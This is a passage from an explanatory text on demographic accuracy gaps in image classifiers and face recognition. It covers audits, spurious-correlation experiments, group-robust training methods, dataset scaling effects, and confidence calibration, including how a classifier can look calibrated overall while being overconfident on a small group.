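A newer comparison does not show whether this gap has narrowed. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built classifiers on Google's Derm Foundation, a model trained on dermatology images. They trained one classifier on both a dataset of mostly white patients and a dataset of Asian patients. On the six diagnoses the datasets share, it correctly classified 72.5% of images in the first and 65.4% in the second. Ethnicity may have little to do with this seven-point difference, because the first dataset supplied more training images and the datasets also differ in the kind of image and in how common each diagnosis is. Neither dataset was designed to test performance on dark skin.

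For chest X-rays, the important error is reporting a sick patient as healthy. In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-served Patient Populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections and measured how often they reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. This happened more often to women, Black patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were higher still for some combinations, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used the classifier to decide whose scans doctors read first, the patients it wrongly cleared would wait longest.

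Better records now make some medical audits possible, but small groups remain a problem. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) used 217,672 mammograms (breast X-rays) from Emory University. About 44% came from African American or Black patients and a similar share from white patients. Their model found 67.9% of the mammograms that doctors had rated suspicious or malignant, and they report that it did notably worse on certain subgroups defined by age, race, breast density and other attributes.

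However, only 384 mammograms came from American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and only 19 of those were in the suspicious or malignant category. If the model's true detection rate for these patients were 68%, chance alone could put the measured rate between about 47% and 89%. An audit of this dataset could therefore miss a serious gap for them or report one that does not exist. The other dataset in the study, from a 2022 competition, does not record race, so nobody can compute a gap from it.

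### Matching two faces

The systems discussed so far assign a label to a picture, but unlocking a phone or searching a police database requires deciding whether two photos show the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the NIST researcher Patrick Grother, describes the steps. A neural network turns each face into a list of features, and the system compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. It declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the system doesn't sort faces into categories such as "person" or "gorilla", it can make only two kinds of error: failing to match two photos of one person (a false negative) or matching photos of two different people (a false positive).

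Whether a false negative or a false positive matters more depends on the use. In NIST's 2019 announcement of a large study, Grother gave the example of a phone that fails to recognise its owner, who can try again. In a one-to-many search, which compares one photo with a whole database, a false positive puts an innocent person on a list of candidates for investigation.

That study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positives were more common among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's finding that African American women had higher rates of false positives in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Some algorithms did not have this gap, and the most equitable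 ones were also among the most accurate.

NIST has continued these tests, and Grother reported in a June 2026 presentation that most of the algorithms submitted since 2019 still have false match rates that vary by group. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, aiming for a false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then compares photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For one algorithm from 2023, the false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

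Searching a database multiplies these rates. If a search compares a face with N other people and each comparison has a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is close to N × f when that product is small. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. The chance that an innocent visitor matches someone on the list is 500 × 0.000001, or 1 in 2,000, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms.

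Suppose a watchlist contains 100 people from the same group as the person in front of the camera. At the 2023 algorithm's rates, a young Polish man would have about a 0.6% chance of a false match, and a Nigerian woman over 65 about a 75% chance. Few real watchlists contain 100 elderly Nigerian women, and some search algorithms adjust their scores so that the formula does not apply to them. But differences also appear in direct tests of one-to-many search. Grother gives a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women in one such test, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

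Face matching has become much more accurate overall since 2019, but the gap between groups remains large in the examples that Grother chose to illustrate a risk. Those examples do not describe the typical algorithm, and the algorithm with the 1-in-72 rate was already three years old. NIST advises buyers to check the figures for the algorithm they intend to use.

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

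An audit compares how well the same software works on different groups of people. Finding out whether the training data caused a gap requires changing that data and testing again on the same people. Outsiders could not do that with the services in Gender Shades, whose documentation did not say what data the companies had used. Raji and Buolamwini found that new versions worked better, but they could not tell from their test whether new training data or some other change caused the improvement.

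Groups also differ in ways unrelated to how often they appear in a dataset. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin in their benchmark might be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. In that case, adding darker-skinned people without those traits would help less than expected. Cameras can also cause errors. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, false negatives rise when photos of dark-skinned people are underexposed or when a camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or very short person.

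Age clearly affects how well face recognition works. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the database photo showed them as young teenagers and the new photo was taken ten years later. It did best on people aged 30 to 60 in the first photo. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so the two photos have less in common, and even a perfectly balanced training set would not change that.

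Poor photography is a less likely cause of false positives, because they occur even between excellent portraits. NIST says that under-representation in the training data can cause them. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as one would expect if their developers had trained on many such faces. But the developers may also have tested more thoroughly on Chinese faces and corrected the errors they found, which would produce the same audit results.

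Recording more about each picture can narrow the possible explanations. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical examples of the same object and noted differences in features such as pose, size, style and whether something blocked the view. Researchers can use such notes to check whether pictures from poorer homes are more often of the kinds that a model misclassifies. Only retraining the model can show whether adding more pictures of those kinds to the training data would help.

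## Is the training data the cause, and does more or better data close the gap?

Outside auditors cannot change a company's training data, but researchers who train their own classifiers can change the data and test again. Some of the clearest such experiments use photos of birds instead of people, because a researcher can cut a bird out of a photo and paste it onto any background.

### How training on the average produces errors on a group

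Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, in which a classifier must decide whether a picture shows a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so the four combinations of bird type and background differ greatly in size.

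| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. It would misclassify every waterbird on land, but those 56 pictures are only 1.2% of the training set, so they have little influence on the average loss.

Training pushes a network towards the background because responding to water or trees lowers the loss on 95% of the pictures. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The bird's shape predicts the label in every picture, but it is harder to extract from the pixels than a large patch of blue.

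Once the network uses the background, it still has 240 training pictures for which the background suggests the wrong label. A large network has enough weights to fit these exceptions one by one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network until it labelled every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Much of what it learned about the rare training pictures did not carry over to new ones.

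They then added a strong penalty on large weights, so the network could no longer fit every training picture. Training kept average accuracy high by fitting the common pictures and misclassifying many of the rare ones. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on new ones, while average accuracy on new pictures was 95.7%.

The same thing happens with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, when a network is trained to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. About 42% of the photos show men, so the rule "men are not blond" is wrong for only about one man in 50. The standard network was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on blond men, the worst group. It did this badly despite training on more than a thousand photos of blond men, so a group's share of the data and the strength of the spurious correlation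 can matter as much as the number of photos.

A medical classifier can learn to recognise a treatment instead of a disease. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in chest X-rays of patients with fluid around a lung. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so the tube predicts the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues also found that classifiers made disproportionately many confident errors on the groups where they were least accurate, including those in Waterbirds and CelebA, which makes abstention less useful for these groups.

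A similar mechanism could have produced the error in Google Photos. If nearly all the people in a training collection have light skin, a network could rely on colouring to tell people from gorillas and make few mistakes in training. This explanation fits the former employees' account, but nobody has published a test of it on Google's data.

### What happens when researchers change the data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds with different mixes of birds and backgrounds and trained the same type of network on each. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.9% when both kinds of bird appeared equally often on land and on water, 73.8% with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, and 38.4% when the training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background. Because the researchers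 changed the mix themselves, the results show that the training data caused the gap in this case.

They also tested the networks on birds in front of plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was then about 94% for all three, even the one trained without any birds on the wrong background. All three had learned features that recognise birds, but the networks trained on the skewed datasets gave the background too much weight when it was present.

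Pretraining on ImageNet gave these networks an advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, but when an easy feature predicted the label perfectly and the useful feature was much harder to learn, the network learned the useful one poorly. For a group entirely missing from the training data, a network may therefore lack usable features as well as a fair weighting of them in the final layer.

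Experiments on face matching were less encouraging. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) tested the common assumption that face matching works worse for women because training sets contain fewer of them. Women made up about 27% of a standard training set, so the researchers trained new networks on two sets that each had the same number of women as men and the same number of pictures of each sex.

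*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of this research, describes tests on four sets of photos, including separate sets of African American and white people. Balancing the training data narrowed the gap between women and men on one set, but overall the gap remained. For women, the similarity scores for two photos of the same person were still closer to the scores for two different people, which makes it harder to choose a threshold that separates them.

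In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) ran 42 training runs, one for each combination of seven ratios of men to women, two datasets and three loss functions. The accuracy gap between men and women was smallest when the training set contained more pictures of men than of women. The training sets that minimised the gap did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a developer who looked only at the gap could choose a system that is less accurate for women than another.

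Balancing training data by race has also given mixed results. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), researchers drew training sets with many different racial proportions from one large collection. Some skewed sets produced smaller differences in accuracy between races than the balanced sets did, sometimes by a wide margin. Adding more pictures of people already in the data could raise accuracy for all races more than adding new people did.

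Balancing removed the spurious correlation in Waterbirds, but in the face datasets it only made the groups equal in size, so one group's pictures could still be harder to match than another's.

### Causes that equal numbers leave in place

Hair explains much of the gender gap in face matching. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) compared accuracy on photos of women and men in which the face filled a similar part of the image. The gap largely disappeared, even for a network trained on far more men than women. A network trained on gender-balanced data did not consistently do better. The selected test set was much smaller than the original, but the result suggests that the original photos of women and men differed in difficulty, because hairstyles that cover part of the face leave less for the system to compare.

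NIST links missed matches to underexposed photos of dark-skinned people, which give the system less to compare. A better exposure setting would help every program that later receives the photo.

Image quality also affects accuracy. In one test, OpenAI's CLIP, which matches text to images, correctly identified the gender of every member of the US Congress, but it did slightly worse on a more varied set of faces. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this was partly because the Congress photos were clear and centred. If one group's photos are more often blurred or badly framed, a classifier will make more errors on that group even if its training set is balanced.

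Wrong labels do more damage in a small group. In Waterbirds, twenty mislabelled pictures would be 0.6% of the landbirds on land but 36% of the waterbirds on land. In dermatology, wrong labels may also be more common in the smaller group, because dermatologists judged photographs of dark skin less accurately. Adding more pictures labelled the same way would repeat the mistakes.

The list of labels can cause errors even when the model and the pictures stay the same. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 10,000 photos from FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race, gender and age. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP was most likely to assign one of the seven offensive labels to people under 20.

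Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) then added the label "child" without retraining the model. In *Evaluating CLIP*, they report that the share of offensive labels fell from 29.5% to 14.7% for people aged 10 to 19, but only from 10.4% to 9.4% for people over 70. Many errors remained, so the missing label was only part of the problem.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Developers who cannot collect more pictures can change what training minimises. Let p₁ to pₘ be the shares of m groups in the training data, and L₁ to Lₘ the average loss on each. Ordinary training minimises

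p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ

Importance weighting applies the reweighting used for covariate shift to whole groups, by multiplying each group's term in the training loss by a weight. The weight is usually 1/p, where p is the group's share of the training data, so the loss becomes the sum of the groups' average losses, L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ. In Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land.

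In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. (The starting figures are higher than those above because the researchers tuned each method more carefully.) On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, weighting lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised a rare group and so reduced accuracy on others.

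Weighting can also lose its effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights clearly affected the results early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Once a network fits every training picture, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by 62 still leaves them close to zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later analysed this effect mathematically. A penalty on large network weights restores some of the importance weights' influence, but developers then have to choose the penalty and the importance weights together.

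Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It minimises

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

The algorithm gives each group a weight and increases it when the group's loss is high, so the emphasis shifts between groups during training. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

Group DRO has the same weakness as importance weighting. When Sagawa and colleagues let the network fit all the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

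The gap between training and test accuracy was still larger for small groups, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training than their measured loss alone would. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

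Kirichenko and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation, based on their finding that networks learn useful features even from skewed data. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its final layer and train only that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The table compares the methods, with the first three rows from Sagawa and colleagues and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues.

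| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Importance weighting | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New final layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

All three remedies greatly reduce the gap but lower average accuracy by two to four points. The differences between the last two rows are too small to rank those methods. Retraining the final layer also used new data, since its balanced pictures came from a separate set that developers normally use only for tuning. In Waterbirds, half of the waterbirds in that set are on land, so some of the improvement may come from extra examples of the rare groups.

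The method may work less well outside such benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

All these remedies require someone to decide which groups matter and to label at least some of the pictures by group. The groups do not have to be exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups.

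### Collecting the missing pictures

New pictures help most when they come from the groups that lack them. The C/√n term gives a rough estimate of the difference. If the drop from training to test performance is inversely proportional to the square root of a group's size, halving the drop takes four times as many pictures. For the waterbirds on land, that means 168 new pictures. Enlarging the whole dataset fourfold in its existing proportions would take more than 14,000 new pictures to add the same 168.

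Collecting pictures of people is harder, because they have to agree to it. In 2019, Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by adding more people with dark skin to its data. The New York Times writes that contractors hired to collect the face scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing". Consent means little if collectors seek out people because they would find it hard to refuse, and here the burden of correcting the dataset fell on members of the group it had left out. The newspaper gives no accuracy figures from before and after, so we can't tell from this episode whether the extra scans helped.

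Researchers have collected faces more carefully on a small scale. The Chicago Face Database contains standardised portraits of 597 people who gave consent, received payment and reported their own race and gender. It is large enough to test a classifier but far too small to train one from scratch.

### Does scale solve the problem?

Another approach is to collect enough pictures from the web that even rare groups appear in many of them. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, but it still made the kind of error that Google Photos had made in 2015. In the FairFace test, it gave one of the four non-human labels to 4.9% of all photos and about 14% of photos of Black people. Agarwal and colleagues published the full results as percentages of each group's photos.

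| Labels | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | 14.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Crime-related | 16.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The two rows have different patterns. White people received the most crime-related labels, although they were probably not rare in CLIP's training data. A shortage of pictures therefore cannot explain all the errors. OpenAI did not release the data, so outsiders cannot check what it contains.

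LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of captioned web pictures, with 400 million and 2 billion examples. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two large CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each collection. Each model labeled the Chicago portraits, choosing from "human being" and the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test. "Human being" was the top label for 18.6% of the portraits with the model trained on the smaller collection, but only 9.4% with the model trained on the larger one. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly with the larger collection, from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

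*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 models, produced more complicated results. The table shows how often three model designs labelled men "criminal" in its test. The first two designs have about 150 million weights and the third has 428 million.

| Model design | Black men, 400 million examples | Black men, 2 billion | White men, 400 million | White men, 2 billion |
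|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

More data reduced the smaller models' errors but greatly increased the large model's errors. The gap between Black and white men widened for two of the three models. It grew from 10 to 46 percentage points for ViT-B-32, even though that model improved for both groups.

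All 14 models gave the animal labels scores close to zero. This is better than CLIP's result on FairFace, but the Chicago portraits are much easier to classify, with controlled lighting and everyone in the same grey T-shirt. The test cannot show whether the models would avoid the error on a dim concert photo.

The high rates for "criminal" also depend on the other labels available. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so models trained on captions may have been less likely to choose that label, even though it was correct. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using a synonym or a different sentence could change the results. The gaps between groups are more informative than the rates themselves, because the models chose from the same labels for every portrait.

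LAION-2B also used a slightly looser standard than LAION-400M for how well a caption had to fit its picture. In the 2023 study, a language model flagged 0.298% of captions as hateful in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of more data and somewhat lower data quality.

A more recent audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used software to find people in the whole dataset and label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million of them. The software classified about 42% as men and 35% as women. It classified about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and could not assign a race to more than half. These labels are approximate, since even two human annotators often disagreed about race.

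The dataset was imbalanced in its captions as well as in the number of people from each group. In pictures whose captions contained words about crime, the share of Black people was 51% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower. Adding more pictures captioned in the same way would give a model more examples of these associations.

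Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether models reproduce such patterns. For more than two thousand words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women rather than men with how strongly CLIP models associated the word with women. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation across words, and the researchers did not retrain a model on changed data, but it is the most direct evidence so far that web-scale models learn the associations in their captions. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

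Larger training datasets may also teach models subtler stereotypes. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the snap judgements people make about character from a face. The more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more closely the structure of its judgements resembled that of human judgements.

A developer who starts from such a model does not have to keep all its associations. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of how bias passes from CLIP to later tasks, cites earlier research on vision models trained further for a particular task, in which bias from the original training affected the final model only when the new data were scarce or biased. A photo service may therefore help an under-represented group more by training on a well-chosen set of its own pictures than by adding another billion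 from the web.

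## Why is a classifier confident when it is wrong?

A classifier makes some mistakes even when its training pictures are well chosen. These mistakes would do less harm if its confidence were low whenever it was likely to be wrong, because developers could then withhold the doubtful labels. But the confidence score only compares the labels on the classifier's list with one another, and training does little to lower the score on unfamiliar pictures.

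### What the score leaves out

Suppose a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" receives a picture of an airplane, and its scores are 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The softmax probability of "cat" is

exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) = 54.6 / 55.6 = 0.98

The classifier therefore calls the airplane a cat with 98% confidence.

Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs can give an airplane a high score if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. If pointed shapes count towards "cat", for example, a tail fin might count too. Training would not have corrected this, because the training set contained no airplanes. They also distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the picture comes from the training distribution. Softmax confidence reflects only uncertainty about the label, so a blurry photo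 of a cat might get 55% while the airplane gets 98%.

If a classifier confidently mislabels a person even though "person" is one of its labels, the network's features must give the wrong label a much higher score than the correct one, and training tends to widen such gaps. A missing label cannot explain this kind of error.

### How training raises confidence

The loss never reaches zero, so even after a network labels every training picture correctly, training can lower the loss further by widening the gap between the scores. For example, raising the score difference in favour of the correct label from 4 to 8 reduces the loss on a picture from 0.018 to 0.0003.

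Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose, a sign that its probabilities had become less reliable. Larger networks, and networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, tended to be more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

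### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a network's confidence can approach 100% as inputs move away from the training examples. The proof applies to a common type of network that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

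The proof uses the fact that these networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, no unit switches between its two behaviours, so the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. Each score is therefore a linear function of the input, and each region has its own formula.

Now take an input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The results lie on a straight line leading outwards. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score for label k is

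sₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is a list of weights, aₖ is a constant, and vₖ · x is the sum of the input's numbers multiplied by those weights. The label with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate. In the cat and dog example, a lead of 4 gives 98.2% confidence, a lead of 8 gives 99.97%, and a lead of 12 gives 99.9994%.

The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the same region. It does not apply to radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to training examples. Hein and colleagues also showed that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all labels far from the data.

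Pixel values have a maximum, so real photos cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles in ten classes. When they scaled up random noise, the network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 8.1. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers brought the values back into range, the network still gave 99.9% of these inputs a confidence above 95%.

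The network was also confident on ordinary pictures from other collections. Its confidence averaged 80.0% on photos of house numbers, for which it had no correct label, compared with 94.9% on new CIFAR-10 pictures, 91.1% of which it classified correctly. The lower confidence gives some warning, but someone who saw a score of 80% would be unlikely to guess that the answer had to be wrong.

Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to all labels on noise, including noise they had altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers but was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photos, which show other kinds of objects in a similar style. A photo of someone from an under-represented group looks much more like the training photos than noise does, so this training would probably do little to lower the network's confidence on it. The theorem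 doesn't cover such a photo either, because the photo is not far from the data in the sense the proof requires.

### Calibration and how to measure it

High confidence is a problem only when it exceeds accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions at each level of confidence are right that often, so that 80 out of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. Formally,

P(the label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

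Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures, and we group its predictions into two bins by confidence. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, of which 22 (55%) are correct. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 48 (80%) are correct. The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 2 + 9 = 11 percentage points.

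A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If half of all pictures show cats, a program that answers "cat" at 50% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that among networks of one type, the more accurate ones could look better or worse calibrated depending on that number.

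### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction removed most of the overconfidence on familiar kinds of pictures. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T))

Developers choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest loss on labelled pictures they kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the airplane's scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the classifier's confidence falls from 98% to 88%. "Cat" still has the higher score, so the predicted label stays the same.

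Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling makes a classifier's confidence more accurate on average, but it adds no information about individual pictures. Suppose a picture of a real cat has scores of 3 and 0. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 95% to 82%, but the airplane still ranks above it, because with two labels no temperature can change the order of the pictures. Temperature scaling also can't prevent the ReLU effect, since a growing lead still grows after it is divided by a fixed number.

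### What happens when the pictures change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used to set the temperature came from the same distribution as those the classifier would see in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the distributions differ. They distorted test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength, and measured the ECE for each of the 80 combinations. The table gives the quartiles of these results.

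| Classifier | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet with temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |

Calibration got worse as the distortions became stronger, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. Temperature scaling helped, but the CIFAR-10 classifier still had an ECE of 18% or more on a quarter of the distortions. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better under strong distortion.

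Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also declined more slowly as distortions grew. More training data did not explain the improvement. For one older design, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE at about 1.85% after temperature scaling.

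Some recent models are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three newer designs tested on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). On a newly collected set of ImageNet-style pictures, the ECE of the newer designs fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, because their accuracy dropped more than their confidence and this partly cancelled the underconfidence.

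Temperature scaling is risky for an underconfident model because correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which raises confidence on every picture, including unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling increased the expected calibration error of a model called EVA by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions.

The newer models' advantage also depended on the task. When Hekler and colleagues adapted such models to photographs of skin lesions and distorted the photographs, calibration again got worse as errors increased. The researchers suggest that the models held up well on ImageNet because their initial training used huge numbers of pictures like those in ImageNet.

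Artificial distortions only roughly approximate the shifts caused by new hospitals or new groups of people. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including chest X-rays from different scanners and patient populations. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models such as CLIP were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

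Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set further improved single models' calibration under shift, but often made it worse on familiar pictures. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so with this method the textures presumably work by lowering confidence on all pictures.

Vision-language models such as CLIP are fairly well calibrated on average. In *M-PFT* (2026), a model without further training had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.9% on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artworks, and a new tuning method reduced it to 2.0%. But calibration can vary widely between subjects. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% across ten datasets, with 1.6% for everyday objects and 9.1% for satellite pictures. Neither set of results shows calibration separately for different groups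 of people.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident for one group

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all at 90% confidence. It gets 828 of the 900 pictures in group A right (92%) and 72 of the 100 in group B (72%). In total, 900 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the classifier is underconfident by 2 percentage points on group A and overconfident by 18 on group B.

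The errors cancel because they fall in the same bin, and the smaller the group, the larger the gap that can go unnoticed. If group B made up only 1% of the pictures, the classifier could be right on 90.5% of group A and 40.5% of group B and still look perfectly calibrated.

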